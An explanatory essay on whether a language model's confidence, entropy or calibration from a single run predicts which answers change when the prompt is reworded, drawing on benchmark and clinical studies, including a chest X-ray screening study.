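# Whether uncertainty estimates reveal a language model's sensitivity to prompt wording

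## Confidence, calibration and changes of wording

Hospitals and companies have begun to use large language models to extract facts from medical notes and record them in a fixed form. These models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Suppose a model is asked which type of multiple sclerosis a neurologist's note documents, and it answers "relapsing–remitting". A colleague at another site then rewrites the instruction in plainer words without changing its meaning, and the model answers "not documented" for the same note. Such edits are common. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors, hospitals and local teams each using their own prompt with the same model.

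A prompt is all the text given to the model, here the instruction and the note. The base prompt is the wording a team used when it built and checked its system. A paraphrase is a reworded input that, as far as its writer can tell, has the same meaning. An answer flips when it differs between the base prompt and a paraphrase. Prompt stability is the degree to which answers stay the same under paraphrase, and prompt sensitivity is the lack of that stability.

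A model produces numbers along with each answer, and anyone with access to them can compute the model's confidence in that answer. If low confidence marks the answers that a rewording would change, the team can identify those answers from a single run. Otherwise, somebody has to write paraphrases and run every note again with each one.

### Where the confidence comes from

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the prompt asks for a one-letter answer, the probabilities of the candidate letters at the first position can serve as the probabilities of the answers.

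If a model gives A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.15, the other 0.25 is spread over tokens that aren't answers. Researchers can drop that 0.25 and rescale the rest to 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. The confidence is then 0.80.

Some commercial services return only text, without token probabilities. A user can still ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but that is a different measurement from a token probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options per question. Their five main models, all small and open, stated confidences 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities on the same questions.

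Two common summaries of the answer probabilities are the margin and predictive entropy. The margin is the gap between the two leading answers, here 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Some authors use the gap between logits instead. Predictive entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and largest when all answers are equally likely. For 0.80 and 0.20, it is 0.72 bits.

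Margin and entropy rank items in exactly opposite orders when there are two possible answers, so they give the same confidence ranking, but with three answers they can conflict. For example, probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 have a larger margin than 0.50, 0.50 and 0, which suggests more confidence, but they also have a higher entropy, which suggests less.

### Calibration and discrimination

The table shows five invented notes with two possible labels. Two models give the same five answers and differ only in their confidence.

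| Note | Answer | Model A: confidence | Model B: confidence | Model B: margin | Model B: entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 2 | right | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 3 | right | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 5 | right | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Model A is calibrated because four out of five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Model B gets the same four answers right, but its average confidence is 96%, so it is overconfident.

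Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bands of similar confidence, often ten of equal width, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Model A has an ECE of 0. Model B's answers all fall in the band from 0.9 to 1.0, with an average confidence of 0.964 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE is about 0.16.

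Discrimination is a different property, the extent to which right answers score higher than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one, with ties counting half. Here the positive cases are right answers, and the table has four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Model A gives both answers the same score in all four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Model B scores the right answer higher in three of the four, so its AUROC is 0.75.

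So the perfectly calibrated model is useless for deciding which note to check by hand, while the overconfident one helps somewhat. Some papers report AUROC and call it calibration, so a claim that confidence is "well calibrated" may refer to either calibration or AUROC. AUROC can also be computed with the answers that flip as the positive cases, in which case it measures how well uncertainty on the base prompt identifies them.

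Temperature scaling, a standard fix for overconfidence, can lower a model's confidence without changing how its cases rank by confidence. It divides all logits by one number fitted on labelled data. Dividing Model B's logits by 2.5 would lower its average confidence to 0.80 but leave the five notes in the same order, so its AUROC would stay at 0.75.

ECE is mostly noise when computed on five items. Karmakar and Chatterjee used 500 for each combination of model, test and prompt. ECE also depends on how the analyst reads the probabilities. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the choice of whether to rescale the probabilities over the valid answers changed ECE by 0.149 on average, almost as much as the difference between Models A and B.

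A conformal set expresses uncertainty as a list of answers. The method can start with 99 notes whose correct labels are known. Each note's score is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label, and the 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new note includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A note with 0.70 on relapsing–remitting, 0.20 on secondary progressive and the other 0.10 spread over the remaining labels gets a set of two, and a note with 0.95 on one label gets a set of one. If new notes resemble the 99, the sets contain the right label at least 90% of the time on average, though the set for any single note can miss it.

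### Counting flips

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of models in clinical decision support, reports how GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered a question and three paraphrases of it. The question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model answered A to the original wording, with a confidence of 85. It switched to C, a chromosome deletion, for the first paraphrase and went back to A for the second and third.

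An item's flip indicator is 1 if any paraphrase changes the answer and 0 otherwise. Its flip rate is the share of its paraphrases that change the answer. Here the indicator is 1 and the flip rate is one in three. If a hundred questions behaved like this one, 33% of paraphrases would flip the answer, but 100% of items would count as unstable. Adding paraphrases can raise the share of unstable items but never lower it, so figures from three paraphrases and from ten are not comparable. Neither measure depends on whether the answers are correct. A change from wrong to right counts as a flip, and a model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording has a flip rate of zero.

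Flips are also a coarse measure, because the probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, built an index that captures these changes. It measures how much the per-token log-probability of a model's response to one wording changes when another wording replaces the first. A model that gives the same answer to both wordings still scores as sensitive if the answer's probability is 0.9 under one and 0.5 under the other.

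### What can change in a prompt

"Rewording" covers several quite different edits.

All items share the instruction, so changing it affects every item. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length. Eleven models complied 49.5% of the time when told to answer "using exactly N words" and 28.9% when told to avoid any other number. The second phrasing is awkward, but an ordinary affirmative sentence with the number at the end also lowered compliance by 18 points in a nine-model comparison. Under another wording, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. The instruction's position matters too. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, moving the instruction away from a short text lowered accuracy by between 6 and 47 points on two classification tests, for all five models.

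A tester can instead reword only the question, leaving the instruction and the answer options the same, or reword the text that the model has to judge. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) reword the text. They change "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy" and keep the question about the line of people the same.

Shifting the answer options and misspelling words also preserve a prompt's meaning, though neither is a paraphrase in the normal sense. Shifting the options lowered accuracy in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of models that read pathology slides. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), keyboard typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 15 points in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering.

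Results for one kind of edit do not carry over to other kinds. On multiple-choice questions, Chatterjee and colleagues found that one 8-billion-parameter Llama model was about ten times as sensitive to a new template (the fixed layout around the question) as to a paraphrase. On open-ended requests, the paraphrase had the larger effect. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024.

### Current models under paraphrase

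*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence. It tested 13 models on reworded questions from four tests. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, automatic checks removed those that changed the meaning, and the models answered with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by five percentage points or less, but individual answers changed much more.

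The clearest example of grades changing while accuracy stays the same is Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It got 16.9% right both on the original wordings and by majority vote over all wordings, yet the majority grade differed from the original one for 23% of questions. The published rates imply that, of 385 questions, the model lost 22 of the 65 it originally got right and gained 22 of the 320 it originally missed, so its accuracy did not change. The other 45 or so changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt at an answer. Larger models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a test of obscure facts changed by 0.1 points, while 14% of its grades changed.

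Grades understate how often rewording a question changes a model's answer, because two different wrong answers get the same grade. On school maths problems, LLaMA-3 8B's answers to two wordings of a question differed in grade 17% of the time and in the number given 29% of the time.

Some of the instability comes from loose paraphrasing. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, and agreement was lowest on the maths problems. When the team also required GPT-5 to approve the maths paraphrases, the share of changed grades fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, roughly halved for GPT-4.1-mini, and hardly changed for the weakest models. Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering leaves their findings intact. That is fair for the weak models, but for strong models on easy maths, loose paraphrasing seems to account for a third to a half of a small effect.

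The same worry applies to an earlier test by Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*. Two 7-billion-parameter models answered about 600 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, first as written and then with only the question reworded. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points, and a manual check found that some paraphrases had added or lost information. Answers changed in both directions, but mostly from right to wrong. Part of that imbalance is to be expected, because a model that starts at 75% to 90% accuracy has many more right answers than wrong ones that could change.

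When sampling is switched on, a model's answers vary even if the same question is repeated word for word, but they usually vary more when the wording changes. In a follow-up on more than twenty models, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four of the models seven wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording. Qwen-3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions disagreed in 6.6% of repeats of one wording and in 17.2% of comparisons between wordings. Disagreement was higher between wordings in 11 of 12 such settings. Across all the models in the follow-up, the median share of questions whose outcome depended on the wording was 55% on TruthfulQA and 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. This sensitivity to wording is also why some researchers sample across paraphrases when they estimate uncertainty, which improved calibration in *Mapping from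 Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

Scoring errors can inflate such figures. Karmakar and Chatterjee saw accuracy on ARC fall to between 10% and 20% when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They traced most of the drop to their own scoring program, which looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

The evidence for newer models is thinner and more mixed. On Jiang and Zhai's ordering puzzles, GPT-5-mini scored 70% with one presentation and 72% with an equivalent one, but in a third of the pairs it got only one version right. Chance accounts for some of that, because the models ran with their providers' default sampling. More reasoning made the answers much more consistent. GPT-5.4's two answers agreed on 79% of pairs without reasoning and on 99% at high effort. Agreement at high effort dropped to 67% in a test that put 2,048 names in the line and also changed how the statements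 appeared.

Medical tests give similar results. The four pathology systems changed 8% to 23% of their answers when prompts were paraphrased, with no detectable change in accuracy. Ten models in *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical policy, kept between 67% and 93% of their answers, though the test had only 15 items. The most reassuring result is in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), where GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models gave the same moral verdict on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs. Ten pairs are weak evidence, though, because a model that changes its verdict on a quarter of all pairs would still score nine or ten about one time in four.

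## The view that confidence already reveals unstable answers

When a model answers yes or no, it gives the answer with the higher logit. Rewording the prompt flips the answer only if it changes which logit is higher. The closer the two logits are, the smaller the change needed. So the answers that flip should mostly be those with small margins, which also have low confidence and high entropy.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this view, using models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It is hard to dispute that less confident answers change more often when a question is paraphrased, but the strength of this effect depends on how far the paraphrase moves the logits relative to the model's usual margins.

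### The boundary argument

Let *m* be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The model answers yes when *m* is positive and no when it is negative, so zero is the decision boundary. The model's confidence in its answer depends only on how far *m* is from zero. It is 0.50 at the boundary, 0.62 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.95 at a distance of 3.

What follows is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that a paraphrase adds a random amount to *m*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, and that *s* is the same for every item. The answer flips if the added amount points towards the boundary and is larger than the distance to it. The probability of that is

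Φ(−|*m*| / *s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| Logit margin | Confidence | Flip probability if *s* = 1 | Flip probability if *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.998 | almost 0 | 0.001 |

With *s* = 1, an answer with a confidence of 0.62 flips under nearly one paraphrase in three, and one with a confidence of 0.95 flips under about one in a thousand. In both columns, the flip probability falls as the margin grows. The strongest form of the view is therefore that, if every item has the same *s*, ranking answers by confidence also ranks them by flip probability, and no other score available before the rewording could do better.

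The table also shows that answers with the same confidence can have different flip probabilities, because the formula depends on the ratio of *m* to *s*. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the margins that MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google that reads images and text, gave to questions and their paraphrases. The two margins differed by 1.63 logits on average, and 14.6% of answers flipped. If the shifts were normally distributed, *s* would be about 2. An answer with 95% confidence would then flip under one paraphrase in fifteen, and the chance that at least one of five independent paraphrases flips it would be 29%.

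When *s* is larger, confidence predicts less accurately which answers flip, even though the boundary argument holds just as well. Suppose we reword 1,000 questions once each, and 100 of the answers have a margin of 0.5 while 900 have a margin of 3. With *s* = 1, about 31 of the 100 flip and only one of the 900, and confidence predicts the flips with an AUROC of 0.95. With *s* = 2, about 40 of the 100 flip and about 60 of the 900, and the AUROC drops to 0.67. Most of the flips now come from the confident answers because there are nine times as many of them.

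So the argument doesn't settle whether the screen is useful. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept this. They expect small margins to be linked to flips, present their contribution as measuring how strong the link is, and do not claim that flip probability rises steadily with entropy. The noise is also assumed to be normal only for convenience. A paraphrase that nudges the model towards "yes" will flip more noes than yeses at the same margin, and if *s* varies between items, confident answers can flip where it is large while hesitant ones stay the same where it is small.

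### Evidence from other tasks

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this view in *ProSA*. They gave three open models questions from CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, using 12 prompt templates. For each question, they measured how often a model was right under one template and wrong under another, and compared that with the model's confidence. In all three models, confidence was highest on the questions where the template made the least difference. They concluded that prompt sensitivity essentially reflects the model's confidence.

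This does not show that a single run is enough, because Zhuo and colleagues averaged the confidence for each question over all 12 templates, and a team with only its base prompt does not have that average. Averaging also creates some of the correlation. If different templates lead the model to different answers, some of them will probably leave it close to the boundary between answers, and those low confidence values reduce the average.

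Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, used the margin from the original input alone. They tested six open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on seven kinds of French task with two to five possible answers. They edited the inputs by removing apostrophes or accents or adding keyboard typos, at a light level and a heavier level that kept all the light edits. For each model, they sorted the answers that were right on the original text into four equal groups by margin. In all six models, the group with the smallest margins had the most changes from right to wrong. The groups with larger margins had far fewer, although Gemma-3 4B also had a noticeable number in the second-lowest group.

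Two details fit the boundary argument well. Flips in the lowest group became more common as the edits became heavier, as expected if heavier edits mean a larger *s*. On one maths question, the light edits changed the probability of Qwen3-14B's right answer but not the answer itself, and the model then switched to a wrong answer when one more accent was removed. The result also extends the argument to questions with more than two possible answers.

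This test was easier than one with real paraphrases would be, though. The edits were small, and even the heavier ones lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The margin should work best when disturbances are small. Yu and colleagues also left out answers that changed from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

Uncertainty on the original input can also predict other failures. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that uncertainty predicted to some extent which answers would fail under a "none of the above" test. Because that test changes the question itself, the result supports the general idea that uncertain answers are fragile but provides little evidence about paraphrases.

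### The chest X-ray study

Sadanandan and Behzadan asked MedGemma-4B whether a given finding was present in an X-ray. They read the logits for "Yes" and "No" at the first token of the answer, ignored all other tokens, and computed the entropy from the two probabilities. The margin between two probabilities gives the same ranking as their entropy, so the results apply to the margin too.

Their main model was Google's MedGemma with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that they had trained to make the model both accurate and consistent across paraphrases. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. The test used 196 other questions from MIMIC-CXR and 861 from PadChest, a Spanish collection not used to train the adapter.

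Each PadChest question had about five paraphrases, taken from an earlier benchmark by the same researchers. Language models wrote and checked the paraphrases, as described in *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). A typical pair is "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" GPT-5-mini was instructed to keep a paraphrase only if its answer would match the original's for every possible chest X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini's decisions on 458 of 500 pairs.

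An item counted as unstable if any of its paraphrases flipped the answer. On PadChest, 114 of the 861 items (13.2%) were unstable. Entropy from a single run on the original question predicted which items were unstable with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% confidence interval 0.778 to 0.864) on PadChest and 0.821 on MIMIC.

The result held when Sadanandan and Behzadan trained the adapter five times from different random starting points, with an AUROC of 0.828 ± 0.021. The five adapters' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, so the signal does not seem to depend on the model being accurate. The researchers also trained an adapter for LLaVA-RAD, a 7-billion-parameter radiology model with a different design. Its entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.83 on 732 PadChest items and 0.905 on 167 MIMIC items.

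Their check on the definition of a flip is less informative than it looks. Some of the rewrites do change the question. "Can you rule out X?" is not the same as "Is X present?", and the right answer may well be different. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore repeated the analysis with stricter sets of paraphrases:

| Paraphrases counted | Number | Unstable items | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
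| Only those that keep the type of question | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
| As above, without negated wordings | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

They conclude that the screen works however one defines a flip. But the strictest definition removes only ten of the 114 unstable items, so the three analyses test almost the same items and could hardly have given different results. Leaving out 857 rewrites also made surprisingly little difference. If many of them ask a different question, the model should have changed its answer to them more often. The adapter may have made the model less sensitive to changes in wording in general, including changes that alter the question.

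For a later experiment in the same project, Sadanandan built a small research model for chest X-rays, whose model card appears on AlphaNeural. The margin from one run detected the model's unstable answers even better than before, scoring 0.923 on held-out images from the hospitals used in training and 0.974 on images from each of two other sources. A method that runs several paraphrases and checks whether the answers agree scored between 0.62 and 0.79. This result strongly supports the view, since the margin did better without using any paraphrases.

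This model was unusually stable, however, with flip rates of 5% to 6%. By the reasoning above, the margin should work best for a model like this, whose margins barely move under paraphrase. The model also seems to have been trained on the phrasings used in the test. When Sadanandan trained the design on half of the phrasings and tested it on the other half, the flip rate was 27%, so the detection scores may not hold for wordings that are new to the model.

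### Whether one threshold is enough

In practice a hospital would choose an entropy threshold, accept the answers below it and send the rest to a radiologist. Researchers call this selective prediction, and they call the accepted share the coverage. Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that one threshold can catch both errors and unstable answers. At 80% coverage on PadChest, the error rate among accepted answers fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The 12.1% corresponds to the 104 items that are unstable under the strictest definition.)

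Both rates fall by more than half, but the accepted group is also most of the data. Converting the rates back into approximate numbers of items gives a clearer picture:

| Group | Items | Wrong answers | Unstable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 861 | 74 | 104 |
| Accepted | 689 | 23 | 39 |
| Sent for review | 172 | 51 | 65 |

Of the 104 unstable answers, 39 (38%) stay in the accepted group. The screen is still useful, because reviewing the fifth of answers with the highest entropy catches 62% of the unstable ones, while reviewing a random fifth would catch about 20%. More than a third of the answers sent to the radiologist are unstable, compared with one in eighteen of the rest. But a hospital that assumed the wording no longer mattered once an answer was accepted would be wrong about 39 of 689 patients' X-rays.

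A stricter threshold catches nearly all unstable answers but leaves most questions unanswered. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose a threshold on a random half of PadChest and applied it to the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. On average, 1.6% of accepted answers flipped and 0.6% were wrong, but the model answered only 21% of the questions. They regard this as the limit of the trade-off and do not recommend using it. Both halves came from the same collection, and they advise each hospital to set a threshold on its own data.

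Entropy is somewhat better at finding errors (AUROC 0.862) than flips (0.823). If the hospital cares only about errors and tolerates a 5% error rate among accepted answers, the model can answer 88.5% of the PadChest questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan present this as a sign that screening sacrifices little coverage. The 88.5% figure doesn't show how many accepted answers are unstable. If the hospital ranks by the same entropy, that number is at least as large as the one in the table, because the table's coverage is only 80%.

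Uncertainty estimates that need more computation did not help on PadChest. Monte Carlo dropout runs the model several times with random parts of the adapter switched off and averages the results. With ten runs, the model could answer 88.4% of questions at the same error target, practically the same as with a single run. Averaging the five adapters did much worse, at 23.8%, because it combined the best adapter with weaker ones. On MIMIC, where all five adapters were reasonably accurate, the average was the best method. These were simple versions of both techniques, and neither varies the wording of the question.

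### How far the result reaches

The chest X-ray study covers only questions with two possible answers. Free text may not have a single boundary from which to measure distance. Sadanandan and Behzadan say free text would need a different measure that groups responses by meaning before computing the entropy.

The paraphrases are another weak point. Clinicians audited a sample of the collection, but only 28 of the 861 PadChest items have a paraphrase that a clinician reviewed individually. Results also depend on the kind of paraphrase. In *PSF-Med*, replacing a term with a synonym flipped 6% to 8% of answers, while changing how the question asks about a finding, for example from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", flipped 25% to 35%. The formula's *s* is therefore larger for some kinds of paraphrase than for others. If a team sets a threshold using kinds that flip few answers, it will miss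 more flips when users reword questions in ways that flip more.

Sadanandan and Behzadan warn that a high AUROC can also come from a bad model. Without its adapter, LLaVA-RAD answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions, and its entropy predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.95, the best PadChest figure in the study. A model that answers yes to nearly everything seldom flips, and when it does, the item is usually one of its least confident, so entropy identifies it easily. But the model is of no clinical use. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore rely on the version with the adapter. Comparing such AUROCs also requires each model's accuracy and flip rate.

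The largest open issue is whether the result holds for a model that nobody has trained for consistency. The adapter cut the share of unstable PadChest items from 74% to 13%, and most deployed models have no such adapter. The main text of the study gives flip prediction for MedGemma only with the adapter. An earlier draft, which Sadanandan and Behzadan prepared for anonymous review, includes the unmodified model, and the results are poor:

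| Model in the earlier draft | Test set | Unstable items | AUROC for flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, unmodified | PadChest | 81.7% | 0.593 |
| MedGemma with adapter | PadChest | 43.5% | 0.711 |
| MedGemma, unmodified | MIMIC | 42.9% | 0.518 |
| MedGemma with adapter | MIMIC | 20.4% | 0.807 |
| LLaVA-RAD, unmodified | MIMIC | 30.8% | 0.881 |

The PadChest rows are weak evidence. Unmodified MedGemma got 42% of the PadChest questions right in the draft, which is worse than guessing, and 79% in the later version. A change in image preparation may explain the difference, since the later version describes a special conversion for PadChest's 16-bit files.

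The MIMIC figure, an AUROC of 0.518, is harder to discount. It means that entropy was almost useless for finding the unmodified model's unstable answers. With the adapter, the model's MIMIC result hardly changed between the two versions, from 0.807 to 0.821, so whatever went wrong with PadChest seems not to have affected MIMIC much. The draft's MIMIC test had only 98 items, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way, but even the top of that range is far below 0.82. The formula also gives reason to expect a low AUROC from a model whose margins move a lot under paraphrase. Unmodified LLaVA-RAD is a counterexample, because almost a third of its items were unstable and entropy still predicted them well. The screen can evidently work without consistency training, but a team cannot assume that it will.

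The draft also shows how a confidence threshold can fail on a less stable model. With the adapter, 43.5% of MedGemma's PadChest items were unstable in the draft. Accepting only the most confident 40% of answers lowered the flip rate to 26.4%, but accepting only the most confident 10% lowered it no further. The later version does not have this plateau, so the image problem may have caused it.

All of these models are small by current standards, but larger ones also flip. SAIL Lab, the researchers' group, maintains a public ranking of models on the PSF-Med questions, and even current flagship models typically change their answer on about one in ten of the hardest pairs. The ranking records flips but not entropy, so it doesn't show whether the flagship models' confidence would have revealed which answers were unstable.

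## The view that calibration and prompt stability are separate

A model could be well calibrated without being stable across prompts, or the reverse, because calibration is defined without reference to other wordings and prompt stability without reference to correct answers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore warn that a system may look well calibrated under its developers' prompt and then behave erratically when another team rewords the prompt. They want developers to measure and optimise stability in its own right.

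Simple arithmetic shows that calibration does not determine stability, but only experiments can show whether confidence predicts which answers will change when the prompt is reworded.

### The same calibration with different flips

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions under a base prompt and again under a paraphrase. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and gets 80 right each time, so its ECE is zero under both prompts. With only two possible answers, an answer flips exactly when the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. The number of flips therefore depends on how much the two sets of 20 errors overlap.

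| Wrong under both prompts | Wrong under the base prompt only | Wrong under the paraphrase only | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The row with 32 flips shows the expected result if the two sets of errors were unrelated. Accuracy, confidence and ECE are identical in all four rows, so one cannot tell from them whether the model has no flips or 40.

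One could object that a model with the same confidence in every answer gives a screen nothing to work with. But the problem remains when confidence varies. Suppose that, under both prompts, the model has a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of the questions and gets 45 of them right, and a confidence of 0.7 on the other 50 and gets 35 right. It is again perfectly calibrated. The errors could coincide in one group and fall on different questions in the other:

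| Group | Errors under each prompt | Flips if only the hesitant answers change | Flips if only the confident answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Confidence 0.7 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| AUROC of low confidence for flips | | 0.86 | 0.22 |

An AUROC of 0.22 is much worse than guessing, because every flip is in the group that would pass the screen. A model can be perfectly calibrated under both prompts and produce either result.

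The boundary argument makes the second result unlikely, though. Moving from 0.9 on "yes" to 0.9 on "no" requires the difference between the two logits to change by 4.4, while moving a less confident answer from 0.7 on one side to 0.7 on the other requires a change of only 1.7. A paraphrase that made the large changes and none of the small ones would be very odd. But this judgment depends on an assumption about how paraphrases change logits, which doesn't involve calibration.

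Temperature scaling can bring a large ECE close to zero without changing which answer the model ranks first. If the model always gives that answer, rewording the prompt flips the same answers as before. A model can also be stable but poorly calibrated. If it answers "yes" to everything with a confidence of 0.99, its answers never flip, however often they are wrong. The two properties can still improve together. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of safety classifiers, training for consistent answers to paraphrases also reduced ECE by up to 40%.

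Real models show the same gap between overall scores and individual answers, as in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a sharper contrast on Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35% right, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across versions of the prompt was no more than about half a point. But 61% of Llama2-13B-Chat's answers and 31% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's changed in at least one version. The versions differed in the order of the answer options, so they were not paraphrases. Ganesh and colleagues used automatic paraphrases on another benchmark, Wiki-FACTOR, where 42% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers changed while its accuracy varied by about one point. They did not check whether those paraphrases kept the meaning. Both results concern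 accuracy rather than calibration, but they show that errors can move from item to item with little change in the total.

### What calibration does guarantee

Calibration does put a limit on flips when it holds under both prompts. If the model is right about an item under both, it has given the same answer twice. Every flip therefore needs at least one error, and the share of flips cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates:

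|*e*₁ − *e*₂| ≤ share of flips ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂,

where *e*₁ is the error rate under the base prompt and *e*₂ the error rate under the paraphrase. The lower limit holds because any item that is right under only one prompt must have flipped.

Both limits come from research on retraining, where engineers worry that a new version of a classifier will change individual predictions. They call the share of changed predictions churn. In an example from Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024), *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on 1% to 19% of items. The upper limit is a lemma in Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*. The proof holds whatever makes the two sets of predictions differ, so it also applies to one model with two prompts.

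Bhojanapalli and colleagues also show that, within these limits, accuracy is a poor guide to how often two runs disagree. They trained the same image classifier several times, and each run was about 92% accurate. With ordinary training, two runs disagreed on about 8% of the images, roughly half the upper limit. When the team removed every source of randomness from training, the runs never disagreed, and accuracy stayed at about 92%.

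A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so one minus the average confidence can replace each error rate in the formula. If a model is calibrated under both prompts and has an average confidence of 0.99 under each, it can change its answer on at most 2% of items. If calibration is imperfect, adding the two ECE values to the limit keeps it valid. With an ECE of 0.03 under each prompt, the limit rises from 2% to 8%.

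At lower confidence, the guarantee is too loose to be very useful. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested LLaMA 3.1 8B on 100 diagnostic questions and found that the model's average confidence and accuracy were both 0.80. If accuracy stayed at 0.80 after a paraphrase, the guarantee would allow up to 40 flips, as in the invented example.

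Calibration under the base prompt alone does not limit how many answers can change under a paraphrase. A model could be 99% accurate and perfectly calibrated under the base prompt, then misread a paraphrase and give the opposite answer to every question, for an error rate of 99%. Using the guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of how the model performs under the new wording, which a team with a single run lacks.

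### Calibration on the items that flip

The example with 40 flips also depends on measuring calibration over all 100 questions together. Each prompt is right on 20 of the 40 questions where the two disagree, so a confidence of 0.80 is far too high there. Both prompts are right on all of the other 60, so 0.80 is too low for those. The two errors cancel in the overall figure.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that if two models give substantially different probabilities for many individuals, the outcomes for a group of those individuals will show that at least one model is wrong, and that the group can be used to improve it. In the example, a team could change the confidence to 0.5 on the 40 questions whose answers flip and to 1.0 on the other 60. ECE would stay at zero, the mean squared error of the probabilities would fall from 0.16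 to 0.10, and confidence would identify every flip. But the team would have to run the paraphrase first to find the 40 questions.

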